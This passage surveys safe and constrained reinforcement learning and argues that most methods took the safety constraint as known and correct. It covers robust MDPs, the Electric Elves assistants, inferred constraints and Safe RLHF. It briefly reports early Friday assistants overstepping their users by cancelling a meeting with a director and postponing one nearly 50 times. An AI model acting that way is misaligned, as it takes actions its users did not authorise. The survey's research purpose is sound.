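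For these sets, finding the worst distribution reduces to minimising a function of one variable. Nilim and El Ghaoui conclude that robustness comes at "practically no extra computing cost". Iyengar's timings, which used a quadratic approximation to relative entropy, are less favourable. On random problems with 500 states, robust value iteration took a little under twice as long as ordinary value iteration, but with 2,000 states it took 650 seconds compared with 136. Iyengar describes these results as preliminary and the code as unoptimised.

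Iyengar also tested robust policies on random problems in which the controller must decide when to stop a process and collect a reward. At 95 per cent confidence, the robust policies lost about 15 per cent of the return if the estimated model was exactly right, but their worst-case return was more than 2.5 times that of the ordinary policies. Robust policies maximise worst-case return, so they must do at least as well by that measure, and the loss under the estimated model is the more informative result.

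*Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty*, by Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong, gave a more practical test, simulating a flight of 360 nautical miles with a possible storm across its path. Forecasts at the time predicted only 28 per cent of storms, and 75 per cent of their warnings were false alarms. The usual practice of avoiding the whole storm zone lengthened the flight by 51.5 per cent. Planning with the exact storm probabilities, and allowing a change of course every 15 minutes, reduced the delay to 8 per cent. When the probabilities contained errors, the delay under ordinary planning rose to at least 25 per cent, and robust planning cut that delay by almost 10 per cent. Robust planning took 8.3 seconds, compared with 3.8 for ordinary planning.

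The uncertainty in this test affected delay much more than danger. The simulated pilot always knew whether a storm was within 15 minutes' flight, and a very high penalty kept the aircraft out of it, so the set of probabilities only had to account for wasted miles.

Later work gave designers more control over the level of caution. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* uses past observations to build a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability, and looks for the policy with the best worst case in that region. *Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty* (2010) replaces the worst case with percentile criteria, which rank policies by the expected return they reach with a chosen probability. If every success probability between 0.7 and 0.9 is equally likely, the gamble's expected payoff exceeds 7.5 with probability 0.75. A designer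 who requires 90 per cent confidence should therefore take the sure reward, but one who needs only 60 per cent should gamble.

### Learning within a stable region

Robust control, a branch of control engineering, also covers designing for a range of possible systems, but the first requirement is stability, meaning that a system's signals stay finite and settle down. A fixed controller that is stable for the whole range usually performs less well on the actual system than one tuned to it. Kretchmar tried to recover the lost performance through learning, by keeping an ordinary linear controller in place and using a neural network to add a small correction to its output.

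The standard theory covers linear systems that do not change, but a network that is learning is nonlinear and its weights change. Kretchmar treats both the nonlinearity and the weight changes as uncertainty. Each hidden unit turns its input $\phi$ into $\tanh\phi$, which equals $\phi$ times a number between 0 and 1. The analysis treats that number as unknown within this range and lets each weight $W_i$ vary between $W_i(1-B_i)$ and $W_i(1+B_i)$. If the system is stable for every combination of these values, it is stable with the real network while the weights change within those limits.

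A program then looks for the largest ranges of network weights that keep the system stable. The network learns until its next update would take a weight outside its range. Learning pauses while the program works out new ranges around the current weights.

µ-analysis, the more common of Kretchmar's two tests, did not strictly support the guarantee. The available software for it assumed that the uncertain parts were linear and unchanging, and Kretchmar concedes that using it was "technically flawed", though a good approximation. The other test, based on integral quadratic constraints, allowed for nonlinear and changing parts, provided that the weights changed slowly enough.

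In *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Static and Dynamic Stability*, Anderson, Young and colleagues tested controllers on a simulated distillation column that differed from the model used to design them. A controller tuned to the model had a total squared error of 0.646, and a robust controller had 0.286. Adding the learner to the robust controller reduced the error to 0.243, a further 15 per cent. Learning without the stability tests eventually performed just as well, but the system was unstable at times during learning. The tests therefore do not seem to have worsened final performance on this task. However, a stable system can still enter a forbidden state. The column could, for example, overheat before it settles.

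### Walking against an imaginary opponent

Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya brought another part of robust control, H-infinity control, into reinforcement learning in a 2001 conference paper, *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, and a journal article of 2005. Morimoto and Atkeson, in *Minimax Differential Dynamic Programming*, used the same idea to plan the walk of a simulated two-legged robot, 40 cm tall and weighing 2 kg. Their model includes a disturbance $w_i$ at each time step $i$, which an imaginary opponent chooses. With $J$ as the original penalty for wasted torque and poor walking, the new objective is

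$$J-\sum_i w_i^{\mathsf T} G\,w_i.$$

The controller tries to minimize this quantity, while the opponent tries to maximize it. The second term penalizes the opponent for large disturbances, so the method doesn't need a fixed uncertainty set. Smaller entries in the matrix $G$ reduce this penalty and make the controller more cautious.

Morimoto and Atkeson compared this minimax controller with a hand-tuned one and with one optimised by the same method but without an opponent. They then added joint friction, which none of the designs had included. The table gives the torque cost, in hundredths of a squared newton-metre, and the number of steps before the robot fell.

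| | Hand-tuned | Optimised, no opponent | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque cost, no friction | 7.50 | 3.54 | 3.86 |
| Torque cost, moderate friction | 8.97 | 5.23 | 5.87 |
| Steps before falling, triple friction | 49 | 24 | Over 1,000 |

When the model was exact, the minimax controller's penalty for torque, based on squared torque, was 9 per cent higher than the ordinary optimised controller's. With heavy friction, the minimax controller was the only one that kept walking. The ordinary optimised controller fell even sooner than the hand-tuned one, probably because it relied more on details of a model that was now wrong.

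Morimoto and Atkeson did not prove which errors the robot can withstand. The method optimises only locally, around one walking pattern. They chose the settings that gave the best combination of robustness and efficiency, and they tested only one kind of disturbance.

A robot that keeps falling over collects little useful data about walking, and the minimax controller solved this practical problem. Morimoto and Atkeson used data from the robot's walks with this controller to learn the effect of the heavy friction, and then designed a new minimax controller with the corrected model. The torque cost fell from 17.1 to 11.3.

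## Why the safety constraint was taken as known and correct

Robust planning allows for errors in the transition probabilities, but the designer still decides what counts as harm. In the flight simulations of Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong, the storm forecasts could be wrong, but the penalty for flying into a storm was fixed from the start. Most methods developed before 2005 also rely on the designer to define harm in advance.

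| Method | Guarantee | Did it hold during learning? | Required knowledge of the dynamics | Who supplied the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming (Derman) | Expected cost within a limit | No learning | All transition probabilities | Planner or officials |
| Exponential utility (Howard and Matheson) | Best trade-off between return and risk | No learning | All transition probabilities | Nobody; harm counts only through the reward |
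| Adaptive control (Altman and Shwartz) | Long-run average cost within a limit | Only as a long-run average | That the system can recover from mistakes | Designer |
| Actor-critic with a multiplier (Borkar) | Expected cost within a limit in the long run | No | No transition probabilities | Designer |
| Blended controllers (Singh and colleagues) | Reaches the goal without hitting a wall | Yes, if the robot can turn instantly | A map | Designer, through the map |
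| Teacher's advice (Clouse and Utgoff) | None | Depended on the teacher | None | Teacher, one step at a time |
| Caution about model errors (Schneider) | None | No failures in three trials | Data from an existing controller | Designer |
| Model checking (Gordon) | Every permitted sequence of actions has the stated properties | Yes | All the agents' possible actions | Designer |
| Worst-case Q-learning (Heger) | Best guaranteed return, in the limit | No | None | Nobody; harm counts only through the reward |
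| Extra weight on bad surprises (Neuneier and Mihatsch) | Convergence to risk-averse values | No | None | Nobody; harm counts only through the reward |
| Lyapunov functions (Perkins and Barto) | Reaches a target set | Yes | Enough to prove that the function falls | Designer |
| Error states (Geibel and Wysotzki) | None in advance; risk estimated after learning | No | None | User |
| Robust planning (Nilim and El Ghaoui; Iyengar) | Lower bound on the expected return | No learning | A set that contains the true probabilities | Nobody; harm counts only through the reward |
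| Learning within a stable region (Kretchmar) | Stability | Yes, with the stricter of two tests | A linear model with bounds on its errors | Designer |

Only the teacher could object to something nobody had written down in advance. Where the table lists no separate constraint, the designer had to include the harm in the reward.

### Three assumptions

A claim that a controller is safe can depend on three separate assumptions: that the dynamics are known, that the controller can detect violations, and that the constraint expresses what people want. Geibel and Wysotzki's learner controls a feed tank without a model of how the inflow varies, but it needs a working gauge to detect violations. If the gauge sticks in the middle of the permitted range, the learner will record no errors while the tank overflows.

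Even with a perfect gauge, the constraint may be incomplete. Limiting only the tank's level would still let the wrong mixture reach the distillation column, so someone had to think of limiting the concentrations too.

Most progress before 2005 was in handling unknown or uncertain dynamics. Reinforcement learning removed the need for a table of transition probabilities, and robust planning tolerated some error in the table. Both still relied on a reward or cost signal that recorded every harm that mattered.

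### A cost that nobody recorded

The one-state machine shows how much a missing cost can matter. With a limit of 0.25 on the average cost, its optimal policy runs fast a quarter of the time and earns 5.5 per step. Now suppose that slow running also does harm, with a cost of 0.2 per step that nobody has recorded. The true average cost is

$$0.25\times 1 + 0.75\times 0.2 = 0.40,$$

which is 60 per cent above the limit. The computed cost is still 0.25.

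With the right data, the share $x$ of fast running would have to satisfy

$$x + 0.2\,(1-x) \le 0.25,$$

so $x$ could be at most 0.0625. The machine would run fast only 6.25 per cent of the time, and the reward would fall to 4.375 per step.

More experience doesn't reveal the mistake, because the cost signal leaves out the harm from slow running. A learner that estimates the average cost from that signal will converge to 0.25. Better knowledge of the dynamics doesn't help either, since a machine with one state has no uncertain transitions.

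A safety margin might help. If the designer lowered the recorded limit to 0.0625, the true cost would be exactly 0.25. But if slow running did more harm than fast running, say 1.2 per step, lowering the limit would increase the true cost. It would go from 1.15 under the original limit to 1.2 under a limit of zero, because the machine would then always run slow.

Robust planning can cover some errors of this kind. Givan, Leach and Dean already allowed a range for each reward, and a planner can do the same for costs. If the designer thinks the cost of slow running is between 0 and 0.2, planning for the worst case gives the 6.25 per cent policy. This policy gives up about a fifth of the reward if slow running turns out to be harmless. The method only helps if somebody already suspects that slow running might do harm.

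The remedy depends on why the cost is missing. If running slowly produces fumes that everyone considers harmful but no instrument measures, the factory needs a sensor. If the operators measure the noise but assume that nobody minds it, they need to ask the neighbours.

### Four explanations

Researchers of the period rarely explained why they took the constraint as given. One possible reason is that many of their problems had physical or contractual limits. A tank can hold only so much, and a network contract may set a maximum delay. Geibel and Wysotzki's examples of error states include a parameter outside its permissible range and a robot's position inside an obstacle. This explanation is an inference, since they don't give it themselves, and it doesn't cover every case. Arizona's road standards, for example, were policy choices.

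Another reason is that a theorem about safety needs a definition of safety. Perkins and Barto come close to stating this when they write that their "remain in $T$" property can express a safety constraint if $T$ is a set of safe states. The proof works for any suitable $T$, whether or not its states are safe. They also warn that the real system may behave too differently from the abstract problem, but that warning concerns the dynamics, not whether the states in $T$ are safe.

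The need to define the safety constraint explains the form of the theorems better than it explains the choice of experiments. Morimoto and Atkeson deliberately tested their walking robot with friction missing from the model. Researchers could similarly have left a harm out of the cost function and measured how much of that harm the controller caused.

In 2015, well after this period, García and Fernández explicitly stated a third reason, that a learner without outside knowledge must encounter harm before it can recognise it. This is a good reason to supply a constraint in advance, but it doesn't show that the constraint is correct. Even a learner that has already caused harm won't recognise it unless the harm affects its reward or cost signal.

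The texts best support a fourth explanation, that choosing the constraint was someone else's job. Geibel and Wysotzki call the risk limit "user-specified" and treat the set of error states as part of the problem definition. Perkins and Barto describe a Lyapunov function as domain knowledge that the designer brings to the task. These statements show who made the choice, but it is an inference that researchers therefore saw no need to study what happens when the choice is wrong.

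Errors in the assumed dynamics were also easier to study than errors in the constraint, because they show up in the data. If a hot machine breaks in 3 per cent of fast steps instead of the expected 2 per cent, an operator can eventually detect the difference by counting breakdowns. If the cost signal omits a harm, the recorded costs will not show it.

### The call to arms

Weld and Etzioni did ask what a safety constraint should contain. In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), they asked how to formalise harm, how an agent could avoid it without excessive computation, what the agent should do when avoiding harm conflicts with its goals, and when it should stop people from harming themselves. They subtitled the paper "a call to arms" and argued that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe.

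"The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)" (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives two examples of harmful side effects from following an instruction. A construction robot told to fill a pothole does so, but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy road. A software agent told to reduce disk use below 90 per cent does so by deleting irreplaceable files that have no backup.

Weld and Etzioni worked with classical planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions with predictable results that leads from a known starting state to a goal. They proposed two kinds of constraint. The stricter, *dont-disturb*, forbids the agent to make a specified condition false if it was true at the start. For a condition $C$, every object $o$ and every step $j$ of the plan,

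$$C(o)\text{ true at the start}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad C(o)\text{ true after step } j.$$

The weaker constraint, *restore*, applies only at the end of the plan. For example, an agent may decompress a file to search it but must compress it again afterwards. The agent obeys a *dont-disturb* constraint even over a direct order, but puts its goal ahead of a *restore* constraint if the two conflict.

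A user could protect the files by requiring that each one either still exists or has a copy on tape. Before adding a deletion to its plan, the agent checks each of the deletion's effects against this constraint. Deleting an uncopied file would violate it, so the agent must copy the file first or reject the deletion. The checking time grows only in proportion to the number of effects times the size of the constraint.

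Because *dont-disturb* constraints compare the result with the starting state, nobody has to describe an ideal world. If everyone can already read a private file, the agent does not have to protect it, but it must not expose any others. The constraints also can't contradict each other, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

The user still has to list the conditions that matter. An agent with a constraint only about files may stop an important program. Weld and Etzioni also assumed that the agent has complete and correct information and that nothing else changes the world. They acknowledged these limits and ended by asking whether such constraints are the right way to represent harm. Perkins and Barto cited Weld and Etzioni's paper in 2002 as a sign of growing attention to safety, but their own method starts from a target set that the designer has already chosen.

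### Constraints written by users

Pynadath and Tambe (2001), in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, replied directly to the call to arms by adding safety constraints to MDPs. The setting was Electric Elves, a University of Southern California system that gave each researcher a software assistant called Friday. Friday rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user for presentations.

An early version of the Friday agents learned its rules from users' answers. According to Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, one agent generalised too far from its examples and cancelled a meeting with the division director. Another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. The team replaced the learned rules with an MDP whose penalties took account of such mistakes, including an infinite penalty for postponing the same meeting a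 fourth time.

Some users still wanted more control over their assistants. Scerri and colleagues explain that users may know their own habits better than the designer does, but probably can't express that knowledge as a reward function and transition probabilities. An assistant could need arbitrarily many interactions to learn it from experience. The researchers therefore gave users a tool to forbid or require particular states and actions. Some users forbade Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime. Users could also require Friday to ask before acting if they were in the office when a meeting was due to start.

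Forbidding a state $s_f$ means that the policy $\pi$ must satisfy

$$\Pr(\text{the system ever reaches } s_f \mid \pi)=0.$$

The algorithm works backwards from the forbidden states. It rules out any action that might lead to one, and if this rules out every action in some state, that state becomes forbidden too. For the two-speed machine, forbidding the broken state rules out running fast while hot. If running slowly could also break a hot machine, even once in a million steps, the hot state would become forbidden, which would rule out running a cool machine fast.

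The algorithm then finds the best policy among the remaining actions. Scerri and colleagues proved that this policy has zero probability of violating a forbidding constraint if and only if the algorithm marks the starting state as safe. The extra computation grows only in proportion to the number of constraints. If the constraints conflict, the agent can alert the user.

This approach lets the people the system affects write the constraints. It assumes that they know what they want and can express it with the tool's features. It still relies on the model, so an outcome to which the model assigns zero probability may happen anyway.

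Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues report that the MDP version never repeated the earlier catastrophic mistakes. But users felt they had less privacy, because their assistants tracked them and posted their locations on a web page. Some started arriving a minute or two early so that their assistants wouldn't classify them as late and delay the meeting. A rule against lunchtime meetings doesn't prevent either effect.

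### Tax rules as constraints

Fixed constraints remained useful where the law set them. In *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Abe, Melville and colleagues (2011) describe a system that New York State began using in December 2009 to decide how to collect overdue taxes. They had introduced the method in a 2010 conference paper with the same title. The system estimates the long-term value of each action from data and treats staff capacity, business rules and legal requirements as constraints. For example, New York must by law issue a warrant before seizing property, so the model has separate states for debtors with and without a warrant.

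Revenue rose by $83 million, or 8 per cent, from 2009 to 2010 with the same resources. It typically rises by 2 to 4 per cent a year, so the system may have accounted for roughly $40 million to $60 million of the increase, although comparing two years cannot rule out other causes. Warrants fell by 9 per cent and levies by 3 per cent, so 35,000 fewer taxpayers faced these measures.

The system assumed that past records show how debtors will respond, instead of assuming known dynamics, but it still took the rules as correct. That is reasonable for the order of warrants and levies, which a program can check exactly. But Anderson, Thomas and colleagues (2012), in *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State*, write that the department's mission also includes respecting citizens' rights and taking action commensurate with each debtor's situation. Whether an action is commensurate is a matter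 of judgement, and a system could follow every procedural rule and still treat somebody too harshly.

### Harms that nobody listed

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, seek a guarantee against harms the designer cannot define. They object that robust MDP methods need approximate knowledge of the whole system, which would require observing every failure state the policy is supposed to avoid. The objection is fair when the uncertainty set comes only from data, but an engineer may also know from physics what a failure would look like.

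The agent assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world. It keeps enough of the most probable ones for their combined probability to exceed a chosen fraction $f$, then looks for the policy with the best expected return in the worst of these models. It can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a person or a policy already known to be safe.

If an event such as a fire has never happened, one of the agent's models matches the true world exactly until the first fire, then predicts zero reward forever. Before any fire, this model and the true model make the same predictions, so no evidence can make the fire model less probable relative to the true one. If $f$ is close enough to 1, the agent keeps the fire model in its set. It then gives any action that would start a fire the lowest possible value, and chooses another action or asks the mentor.

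Let $w$ be the initial probability of the true model, and let $k$ be the initial probability of the fire model divided by $w$. The probability that the agent never starts the first fire is at least

$$1-\frac{1-f}{k\,w}.$$

If $w$ is 0.01 and $k$ is 0.001, a 95 per cent guarantee requires the agent to consider all but one two-millionth of its belief. The theorem applies even if the designer hasn't defined a fire, but without some idea of the event the designer can't calculate $k$ and check that $f$ is high enough.

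This result does not require a correct list of harms, but it relies on several other assumptions. The true world must be among the agent's models, and the event must not be too complex for those models to detect. The mentor must also be trustworthy, because the theorem does not rule out the mentor starting the fire, and after one fire it no longer rules out another. The argument does not depend on the event being bad, so the agent will also avoid harmless or beneficial events that have never happened before. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the calculation is intractable unless the set of models is very simple.

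### Constraints inferred from behaviour

A learner can also try to work out the constraint by watching an expert. *Inverse constraint learning* assumes that the expert earns as much reward as the constraint allows. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), the learner knows the reward and looks for a constraint that explains why the expert passed up more rewarding behaviour. For example, if a driver always takes the long way round a field, there may be something dangerous in the field.

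*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy et al., 2025) found that methods for inferring a constraint from expert demonstrations generally don't recover the one the expert had in mind. Suppose a driver must not hit a tree and needs ten metres to stop from full speed. A careful driver is never five metres from the tree and heading straight for it at full speed, because a collision would then be unavoidable. The demonstrations therefore look the same whether the rule forbids only hitting the tree or also forbids getting into that position.

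Their proof considers a learner that compares how often two policies visit each state, with $\rho_0$ for a policy without the constraint and $\rho_E$ for the expert. The learned cost is

$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_0(s)}{\rho_E(s)}.$$

The cost is infinite in any state that the unconstrained policy visits and the expert never does. In the idealised case where the expert sometimes visits every state from which failure is avoidable, these are exactly the states from which the expert could not avoid failure.

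Qadri and colleagues inferred constraints from about 200 demonstrations for each of two simulated cars, one more agile than the other. The constraints resembled the regions where failure was unavoidable, which were larger for the less agile car. A constraint learned from that car would therefore make the agile one too cautious. Using a learned constraint in place of a hand-written one assumes that the next system will move much like the one in the demonstrations.

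The one-state machine has a similar ambiguity. An expert who knows about the hidden cost of slow running will run fast 6.25 per cent of the time. A learner might infer that slow running is harmless and that the limit on fast running is 0.0625, which fits the behaviour perfectly. Suppose the factory then halves the permitted cost to 0.125, and the operator can also switch the machine off at no cost and for no reward. The learner would halve its own limit and run fast about 3 per cent of the time and slow otherwise, with a true cost of 0.225. The best way to meet the new limit is to run slow for 62.5 per cent of the time and switch off for the rest.

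Until recently, inferring a constraint usually required known dynamics, risky exploration or recordings of potentially unsafe behaviour. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use only safe demonstrations, from which they first learn an approximate model of the dynamics. They then apply the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which extend Lagrange multipliers to inequality constraints. With the dynamics left out for simplicity, one of these conditions is

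$$\nabla r(x)=\lambda\,\nabla c(x),\qquad \lambda\ge 0,\qquad \lambda\,c(x)=0,$$

where $r$ is the reward and the constraint requires $c(x)\le 0$. If the expert could still gain reward by moving in some direction, $\lambda$ must be positive and the expert must be at the edge of what the constraint permits.

The learned model also generates imaginary runs close to the demonstrations but with higher rewards. The method treats these as evidence of unsafe behaviour, assuming the expert would otherwise have chosen them. In simulated robot tasks, it recovered constraints more accurately and led to safer behaviour than earlier methods that learn from fixed data.

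The method no longer needs known dynamics or unsafe data, but it assumes that the learned model is accurate near the demonstrations, that the reward is usually known, and that the expert's behaviour is at least locally optimal. If the expert missed a better route through ignorance or habit, the learner could treat that route as forbidden even if it is safe. The demonstrations also provide little information about dangers that the expert had no incentive to approach.

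### Costs learned from human judgements

People can also judge behaviour directly. In Safe RLHF, a 2023 method for training language models with human feedback, people compare pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label each answer as safe or unsafe. One model learns a reward from the helpfulness judgements, and another learns a cost from the harm judgements. Training then maximises the expected reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit, adjusting a Lagrange multiplier along the way, much as Borkar's constrained learner does.

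Learning the cost model from raters' judgements removes the need to write a formula for harm. It assumes that the raters recognise harm and that the model correctly predicts their judgements of new answers. The constraint applies to the model's score, so the problem with the one-state machine can recur. If the model gives slow running a cost of 0 when people would have given it 0.2, the optimal policy will again exceed the true limit by 60 per cent. Raters who see only the text of an answer may also miss harm to someone outside the conversation, and the model will then learn to score such answers as safe.
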